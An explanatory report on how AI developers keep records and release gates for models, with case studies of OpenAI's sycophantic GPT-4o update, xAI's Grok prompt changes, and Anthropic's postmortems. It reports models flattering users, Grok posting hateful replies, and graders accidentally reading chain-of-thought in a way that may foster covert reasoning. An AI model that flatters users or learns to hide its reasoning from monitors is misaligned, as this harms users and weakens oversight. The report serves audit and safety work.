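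In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Horace He and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

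The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A model's answer can depend on how busy the server was. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. This changes the results only slightly, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too.

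The lab rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This slowed the server. With a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the usual software, 55 on the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS soon built the method into SGLang, a program for serving models, and described the work in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

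Even then, the results may differ on other chips or with other software versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of chips can significantly change a model's responses, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence that a record is false. The auditor can ask the question many times and see how often the recorded answer comes up, but a rare answer may still be genuine. It is better if the developer stores the original output with the chip type and software version. The developer could also run important tests in deterministic mode, although this is slower.

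Repeating the training is even harder. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a common operation, used in training to calculate changes to the weights, is often faster when the order of additions isn't fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its own answers, so a small difference in one answer affects later steps. Anyone who repeated the 21 days of training behind Olmo 3.1 would probably get a slightly different model, with a different hash.

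For the same reason, a developer cannot delete an old version's weights and count on recreating them from the data, code and settings. The recreated model might behave much like the old one, but an auditor investigating a particular answer needs the weights that produced it.

### Storage and ordinary logging

Keeping checkpoints takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model is about 64 gigabytes. The first stage of Olmo 3's training ran for 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of 8 million, or roughly 690,000 steps. Saving a copy every 1,000 steps would take about 44 terabytes, and copies that training can resume from are several times larger. Developers can save less often where they expect less interest. For Olmicro, Ai2 kept a checkpoint only every 5,000 steps in the long-document stage of the four smaller models. But a developer should keep every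 version that reached users, since an auditor will ask about those.

Logs are much smaller, but developers usually write them for their own engineers. *Automated File-Level Logging Generation for Machine Learning Applications using LLMs* (2025) reports that Foalem and colleagues found "info" and "warning" to be the most common log levels in machine-learning applications. Developers use these levels for routine progress messages and for problems that do not stop the program. Such messages help with debugging but may omit the version, which an auditor needs.

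The same summary cites Kabinna and colleagues, who found that developers change 20 to 45 per cent of a software project's logging statements at least once. Some of those changes will improve the logs, but others will drop a field, as the hospital engineer's change did. A team can catch a dropped field by comparing the fields in the old and new logs at every release.

### When graders could read the model's reasoning

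Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. If the grading program has access to the reasoning during training, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes it less reliable as evidence. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's reasoning.

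Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let grading code see the reasoning of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on their ability to reason covertly or keep secrets.

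To calculate a figure like 8 per cent, a developer must know which task each episode came from and what that task's grading code received. Without such records, it could only report that an unknown part of the training had gone wrong. OpenAI found similar errors in its own training in 2026. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how OpenAI built a system that detects the error automatically and used it to scan earlier training runs. The company could not have done this if it had kept nothing from those runs. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was unaffected and that it found no clear loss in how well the reasoning can be monitored, though it cannot rule out effects that are harder to measure. The reviewer found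 most of this evidence reassuring.

Outsiders see only part of such records. To protect intellectual property, Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its update, including part of the passage about this error. Technical staff and some external reviewers can read the full version, and Anthropic asks its reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. If a company publishes the hash of a confidential dataset on the day of release and shows the data to an auditor a year later, the auditor can confirm that it is the same data.

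Records are also of little use if nobody reads them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that an earlier and separate error had already exposed reasoning in Opus 4.6, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples. It estimates, while calling this speculation, that a person who read 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one faulty episode is

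1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998

For an error in 0.01 per cent of episodes, the chance is only about 1 per cent. The reader must also know what to look for. Redwood Research makes this a condition of its estimate, because someone checking only whether the scores were fair might see the reasoning in the grader's input and not recognise it as an error.

For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests an automated test that can run on many episodes. Software changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode, then runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than it normally does between runs, the grader probably has access to the reasoning. A developer could run this test on every new type of task before training on it. Redwood Research guesses that one person could set up a process for catching most such faults before training in about two weeks.

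## Two failed release reviews: OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok

A developer with good records still has to decide whether to release each update. Two companies got this wrong in 2025 and later explained what happened. OpenAI reviewed a faulty update to its GPT-4o model and released it because no test in the review measured the fault. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, someone changed the Grok chatbot's instructions without any review.

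### OpenAI's April 2025 update

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's short notice *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

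Within six days, users had therefore received at least three combinations: the new weights with the original prompt, the new weights with Sunday's prompt, and the old weights. An auditor investigating a conversation from that Monday would need to know which combination produced it. Outsiders had very little evidence. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the faulty version's prompt, and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. But OpenAI blamed the training for the fault and had rewritten the prompt as a remedy, so a difference between the two prompts could not establish the cause.

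### What each check could detect

The update went through four kinds of checks. OpenAI published no scores from any of them, so outsiders have only its description.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. They could reveal a loss of skill, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

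In spot checks, experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. This was the only check that could find a fault nobody had thought to measure. Some testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. Testers' impressions also have no pass/fail threshold, and a few testers can't tell how often a problem will occur among millions of users.

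OpenAI's safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, such as people seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. Sycophancy harms users who have no bad intent, such as someone the model congratulates on a reckless decision. OpenAI had tests for some other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

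Finally, OpenAI ran small A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. The tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These show whether people like the answers, and people often like flattery. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training, so the tests partly measured what training had just optimised. This made them a weak check on whether that was the right thing to optimise.

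### How separate improvements may have combined

OpenAI develops many small adjustments separately, tests each one, and then combines them into a single model. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, users' stored memories and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

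A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that, in reinforcement learning, an honest answer normally scores 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 1.2 points. With any one of them, the honest answer still leads by 1.8. With all three, the lead is

3 − (3 × 1.2) = −0.6

and training now favours flattery. In reality, memory and newer data are not simply points in a score, and OpenAI said only that each change may have contributed.

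Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical, since three changes give 2³ = 8 possible models and ten give 1,024. For ten changes, a developer can instead train ten extra models, each with a different change left out. This helps to find the cause of a fault, but it can miss the cause when any of several changes could produce the fault by itself.

But OpenAI had also tested the combined model before release. The interaction made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI released it because of the missing test.

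### Why the testers' doubts did not stop the launch

OpenAI's evaluation results were good and its A/B tests were favourable, but a few testers were uneasy. OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in a comment also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was to put automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' concerns.

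The testers turned out to be right, but OpenAI has not said how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped every release because someone felt uneasy would release very little. A more practical rule would be to delay a launch when a tester has an unexplained doubt, until someone has turned that doubt into a test. In this case, the team could have written a few dozen messages in which users describe bad plans and compared how the old and new versions responded.

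An auditor could also have found the gap without using the model. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that the Spec had an entire section on it. Comparing the Spec with the list of tests that could block a release would have shown that none of them covered sycophancy.

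### Which repairs OpenAI carried out

OpenAI promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to let problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative. It would give spot checks more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and better evaluate whether models follow the Spec. It would sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, in an "alpha" phase. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

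OpenAI's promise of new tests is the easiest to verify. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests, includes results for sycophancy. The main chat model did nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. In October, OpenAI published an addendum that introduced a test set for emotional reliance and compared the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model, as a regression test should.

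It is less clear whether these results can stop a release. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on emotional reliance and mental health, among other categories, and released it. The decline may have been small enough to accept, but readers who don't know the threshold can't tell whether the results can block a release or are only published. The GPT-5.1 card also gives early results from A/B tests, which have not become the norm. In the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI notes that results come from offline tests unless it states otherwise.

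OpenAI now announces some small changes. On 22 January 2026, its release notes listed a new system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and on 10 February it announced an update to the same model's style and quality. The January note describes the intended improvement but lists no known limitations, although OpenAI had promised to include them. It is unclear whether OpenAI ran the alpha phase or now gives testers' doubts more weight.

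If OpenAI kept the faulty April version and its prompt, it could test the repairs directly by running today's release gate on that version and seeing whether the gate blocks it. Outsiders can't do this, because OpenAI withdrew the version within days and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Grok's prompt changes in February and May 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok has its own app and also replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed a new line in its system prompt, which xAI left open for them to read. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported, it told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. xAI reversed it, and Babuschkin considered the episode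 evidence that the system was working, since the open prompt had let users find the problem. But this kind of check works only after a change has gone live.

It happened again three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt of the bot that replies on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck tried it with a photo from a dog show and got the same kind of answer. She told the Associated Press (Newsday, 2025) that the replies made nearly identical points whatever the question, which suggested that someone had written them into the instructions.

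xAI's explanation came nearly two days after the change. VentureBeat printed the statement, in which xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not publish the altered prompt, name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review.

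A change could therefore bypass an existing review procedure. An auditor who read only xAI's written policy in April would have found a release gate for prompts, and might have concluded that nobody could change a prompt alone.

### The July failure

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a new instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on another new instruction, to assume that media viewpoints were biased. That day, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off in the afternoon.

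The company's explanation changed over the following days. On 9 July, in a statement quoted by CBS News, xAI spoke of updating the model where its training could be improved, while Musk said that Grok had been too willing to follow users' prompts. Late on 11 July, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a software update. It said that the update, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, had unexpectedly added old instructions to the prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours.

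xAI identified the harmful lines through ablations, which are experiments that remove one part at a time and check whether the behaviour changes. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of a post and reply like a human. When the thread was hateful, Grok continued in the same tone.

Publishing the prompts had not revealed these instructions. Willison searched the prompts' history on GitHub and could not find the line about offending people. He had earlier guessed that the newly published lines about media bias and political incorrectness were the cause. He noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand, and he recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. Automatic publishing would still miss any text that the software adds to the stored file before sending it to the model. To capture everything,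 xAI would have to record the complete text that the model receives.

The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that the prompt fully explained the behaviour, since a few lines would not push other companies' models into praising Hitler. The old instructions may still have set it off in a model that was unusually easy to provoke. Someone with the complete prompt could test this by giving it and the same threads to several models, but a developer needs to preserve the threads and the exact software as well.

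xAI said that it then tested the repaired system on simulated versions of the posts and threads that had caused the trouble. If it runs these at every release, they become regression tests. It also used the public record more effectively soon afterwards. In mid-July, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and that it repeated the "MechaHitler" joke when they asked for its surname. xAI changed the prompts and published the new text on GitHub, so anyone could read what it had changed.

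### Telling the two faults apart

A gate that measures the wrong things needs better tests. More tests will not help if employees can go around the gate. The affected users cannot tell which fault a company has, since in both cases a chatbot simply starts to behave badly after an update. An auditor could tell from records like these:

| Record | If the gate measured the wrong things | If the change skipped the gate |
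|---|---|---|
| Test results linked to a hash of the complete configuration | They exist for the version that went live, and it passed | They are missing or belong to another version |
| Approval | Someone with the authority to approve it did so before release | Nobody approved it, or its author did so alone |
| The list of required tests on that day | It has no adequate test for the fault | It may include a test that would have found the fault |
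| Access log of the live system | The change came through the normal release software | Someone changed the live system directly |
| A rerun of the old tests on the stored version | It passes again | It may fail |

The auditor also needs a list of everything that went live, generated by the servers rather than the release team. Otherwise, a change that skipped the gate may not appear in any record, and the release team's files will look complete. The unlogged email in Zhao's example poses the same problem, and a record from a second source solves it in the same way.

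OpenAI's description of its April update matches the middle column, but the records should also include the testers' doubts and the reason for overruling them. If a company records only the final approval, an auditor may conclude that nobody noticed a problem, and recommend hiring better testers when the company already has good ones.

xAI's account of Grok's May incident matches the right-hand column. The July failure is harder to classify. xAI said that it normally tests a new model by itself and then with Grok's prompt and tools, but it did not say whether the software update of 7 July went through those tests. The update may have skipped them because nobody regarded it as a change to Grok's behaviour. Or xAI may have tested it with a prompt that lacked the old instructions, and so tested a system that users never received. It is impossible to tell which happened without a record of the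 complete prompt used in testing and in the released system.

### Authority to change a live system

After the February incident, xAI could have made it technically impossible for an employee to change a prompt without a second person, which is more reliable than telling employees to ask first. One employee submits the new text, a colleague approves it, and only the release software has permission to write to the live system. An auditor can test this by asking an employee to attempt an unapproved change on a copy of the system and checking that it fails.

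The same protection has to cover everything that can change the prompt. A strict rule for the prompt file would not have stopped July's update if the old instructions came from other code.

In an emergency, a full review before release can take too long. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night, and waiting several days for tests would have left users worse off. For such cases, a developer can provide a faster route in which two named people approve the change, it expires after a day or two, and the full review follows. The audit trail should mark every use of this route, because a team that uses it each week has in effect replaced the normal review.

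Restoring an earlier version is safer than writing a new prompt at night, because the earlier version has already been tested and used. But OpenAI changed the prompt quickly, while the rollback took a day. A developer that can roll back within an hour has less need for untested fixes.

### Review when AI writes most of the changes

Human approval protects users only if the approver examines the change, which is becoming harder as AI increases the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal to double each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

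The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared the change in each one's output after starting with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. By this measure, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose more, to 2.09 times its earlier level, but the researchers could not determine how much of the remaining increase came from AI. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

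The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company made up the difference mainly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically. Waiting times fell, but mainly because fewer changes got a careful human review. Among those that did, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

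Despite all this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. As He and colleagues argue, this is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not show that the review still works, because the number of reversals rose. At the level of AI use in April 2026, there were 1.4 times as many reversals per developer as before, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. A team that once had 20 reversals among 1,000 pull requests would now have 28 among 1,800. The share falls from 2 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, but the team has eight more faulty changes to deal with.

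The reversal rate also leaves out faults that nobody notices or traces to a particular change, faults that developers fix without undoing the change, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues had no data on incidents or on defects that users experienced. The rate gives every reversal the same weight, so OpenAI's withdrawal of the April update would count the same as undoing a change to the colour of a button.

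AI developers face similar pressure to this company, which does not develop AI itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. The paper also found that, in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had risen while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

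An approval, like the grants in Zhao's email example, does not show how closely the approver looked. The audit trail should therefore also record whether a human or a program reviewed the change, and whether the reviewer left a comment. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to criticise, and staff could write empty comments if managers count them.

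Bodkin and colleagues propose to test this understanding directly. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They must explain its design, how the code behaves and how they made it, but not why the resulting model acts as it does, which often nobody knows. If they fail, they must stop that work and any release that depends on it until they can explain it. After repeated failures, their unit loses its authority to release updates and must roll back the affected ones. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for auditing frontier developers that makes further work depend on passing such a test.

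## Changes around the model: Anthropic's postmortems of 2025 and 2026

A chatbot or agent can get worse even if nobody retrains the model. Anthropic has twice traced complaints about its Claude models to changes in other parts of the system, and both times it published a postmortem, an engineering account of what went wrong. The faults in 2025 were in the software that runs the models on chips, and those in 2026 were in the settings, harness and system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All six changes described in the postmortems passed Anthropic's checks and reached users.

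### Three serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* begins by describing how the company serves Claude. The models run on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and customers reach them through Anthropic's own API (the interface programs use to send requests) or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic aims for the same quality across all these chips and services.

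The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic had set up servers for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens at once, and some ordinary, shorter requests went to those servers by mistake. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, misrouted many more, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to keep being sent there. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's service the share never exceeded 0.18 per cent, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September, and it took until 16 September to reach all of its own platforms and Google's.

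The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers with Google's chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

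The third fault had been hidden by a workaround for another one. Claude draws each token at random from the most probable candidates. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, which led them to rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th) they deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

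This fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September, then rolled it back for Opus 3 on 12 September after users described matching symptoms. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too. It has since replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which is slightly slower.

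### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic's checks at the time included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers, and a first release to a small "canary" group. Anthropic concedes it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task could go wrong partway through and still end with a correct answer. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, and staff had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected the load balancing.

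The first fault was also hard to detect because it was small. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a benchmark run through the live service in early August would have scored less than one percentage point lower, and one that bypassed the load balancer would have been unaffected.

It would have been much easier to check the routing directly. If 0.8 per cent of conversations go to the wrong type of server, the chance that 375 test conversations include at least one of them is

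1 − 0.992³⁷⁵ ≈ 0.95

Each test has to be a separate conversation, because later messages in a conversation tend to go to the same server as the first. If the system records which server handled each request, nobody has to judge the answers.

This fault would also have been hard to catch with a canary release. The share of misrouted requests stayed small for 24 days, until a second, seemingly unrelated change increased it. Most trial periods would have ended by then.

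### Conversations that engineers may not read

Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. The controls protect users, but they kept engineers from reading the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

To explain a bad answer, auditors want the full conversation and the exact configuration that produced it. But a company that kept every conversation and opened them all to investigators might well fail a privacy audit. The conversations that users report are a poor sample. A user will probably report a Thai word in an English answer but may not notice a slightly worse plan for a program, so auditors can't tell from the number of reports how common each fault was.

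Some of the evidence can be collected without reading users' conversations. A request log can record the server type, software version, settings and time since the last message without storing the text. Anthropic reports the shares of requests affected by the misrouting but not by the other two faults, perhaps because routing leaves such a record. A program could count the answers that contain characters from an unexpected script and report only the total. For healthcare and other regulated fields, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends testing that logs mask sensitive content but keep enough about prompts, model versions and outputs for an investigation. A developer can also send invented conversations, which anyone may read, through the live service.

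None of this helps with a fault that occurs only in certain real conversations. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) suggests controlled access, secure environments or independent auditors for evaluation data that are too sensitive to publish. The same approach could work for conversations. An auditor might run an analysis inside the developer's systems and take away only the results, with an audit trail recording each conversation that a person opened.

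### Three product changes in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes faults in Claude Code and two related products. The API and the serving software were unaffected, which Anthropic could confirm immediately.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Many users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

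On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles sessions resumed after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the program from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

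The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code along with the other code needed for context. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

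The third change came on 16 April, when Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions, but in combination with other prompt changes, the instruction made Claude worse at coding. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

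The change in reasoning effort was the only one of the three that did what its designers intended. The tests had detected the loss in quality, and Anthropic accepted it in exchange for speed, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff. In the same postmortem, Anthropic writes, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Whether that is true depends on whether "models" includes the default settings through which most people use them. An auditor would have to settle what "models" covers before looking for evidence, as with the claims in Zhao's method.

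### How three changes looked like one decline

The changes affected different users at different times. Users who had chosen high effort did not notice the new default, and those who finished every session within an hour never triggered the bug. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which staff at first could not distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

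An example with invented success rates shows why. Suppose Claude Code normally completes 70 per cent of tasks. The lower effort reduces that rate by 2 percentage points for the 80 per cent of users who keep the default. The bug reduces it by 10 points in resumed sessions, which are 15 per cent of all sessions, and the length limit reduces it by 3 points for everyone.

| Period | Changes in force | Resumed sessions | Other sessions | All sessions |
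|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | 68.4% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort and bug | 58.4% | 68.4% | 66.9% |
| 7–9 April | Bug | 60% | 70% | 68.5% |
| 10–15 April | None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 16–19 April | Length limit | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The rate in the last column falls, recovers and falls again, each time by a few points. A team looking only at that column could easily blame chance, or a single fault that comes and goes. The bug is obvious in the column for resumed sessions. By the method explained below, about 360 resumed sessions from before and after 26 March would usually be enough to detect it, compared with about 15,300 sessions of all kinds. The team would have to think of grouping sessions this way, but it could do so without reading them, as long as the log included the time since the last message.

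Even with dates, a user of Opus 4.7 could not tell whether the new model or the length limit had caused a worse answer, because both arrived on 16 April. *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), describes changing the model and prompt together as the riskiest kind of update. It advises testing the new model with the old prompts first and introducing the new prompts only once that baseline is stable. Anthropic's new prompt also went to users of Opus 4.6, so comparing their results before and after 16 April could help to separate the prompt's effect from the new model's.

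Some users investigated for themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes it identifies. Session files are useful to outside auditors because users can share their own without Anthropic opening anyone's conversations, but an auditor cannot tell from them which of Anthropic's changes caused a symptom.

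InfoQ also reports a complaint that Anthropic published benchmark results obtained with one prompt, then changed the prompt without telling users. A Reddit user said the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. Publishing each live prompt automatically, as Willison recommended for Grok, would have helped show whether this was true.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

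During the investigation, Anthropic ablated the system prompt line by line, using a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release. On one of these evaluations, the length limit caused a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because the older model was equally affected, the release of Opus 4.7 could not be the whole explanation.

Anthropic has not published the number of lines, evaluations or test items, or whether the 3 per cent means percentage points. These details matter because a team that makes many comparisons will find some drops by chance. If a prompt has 40 lines, none of them harmful, and the team tests each at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it should expect two false alarms, one of them an apparent drop. Chance is a less likely explanation here because a second model showed a matching result, but both models presumably answered the same questions,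 so the results are not fully independent.

It is also unclear why the earlier tests found nothing. They may not have covered the kind of coding that suffered, as OpenAI's tests had not covered sycophancy, or they may have had too few items on it to detect a small drop. An auditor can tell these explanations apart only if the developer records how many items each evaluation has and how the old and new versions did on each one.

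### How many test items a regression test needs

Suppose the old version of a system passes 70 per cent of test items and the new one would pass 67 per cent in the long run. The team wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this (the test's power), and accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of items:

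N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 7.85 × σ² / δ²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power, δ is the drop to be detected, and σ² measures how much the difference between the two versions varies from item to item.

If each version answers its own random set of questions, the samples are independent and their variances add up:

σ² = 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.4311

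N = 7.85 × 0.4311 / 0.03² ≈ 3,760 items for each version

Much of that variation arises because one version may happen to get easier questions. If both versions answer the same questions, this source of noise disappears, and only the items on which they differ matter. Let d be the share of such items. If d is 10 per cent, then

σ² = d − δ² = 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991

N = 7.85 × 0.0991 / 0.03² ≈ 860 items

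Among 860 items, the two versions' results would differ on about 86. The new version would fail roughly 56 that the old one passed, and pass 30 that the old one failed. If neither version were better, the split would be close to 43 and 43. This comparison is called McNemar's test, published in 1947.

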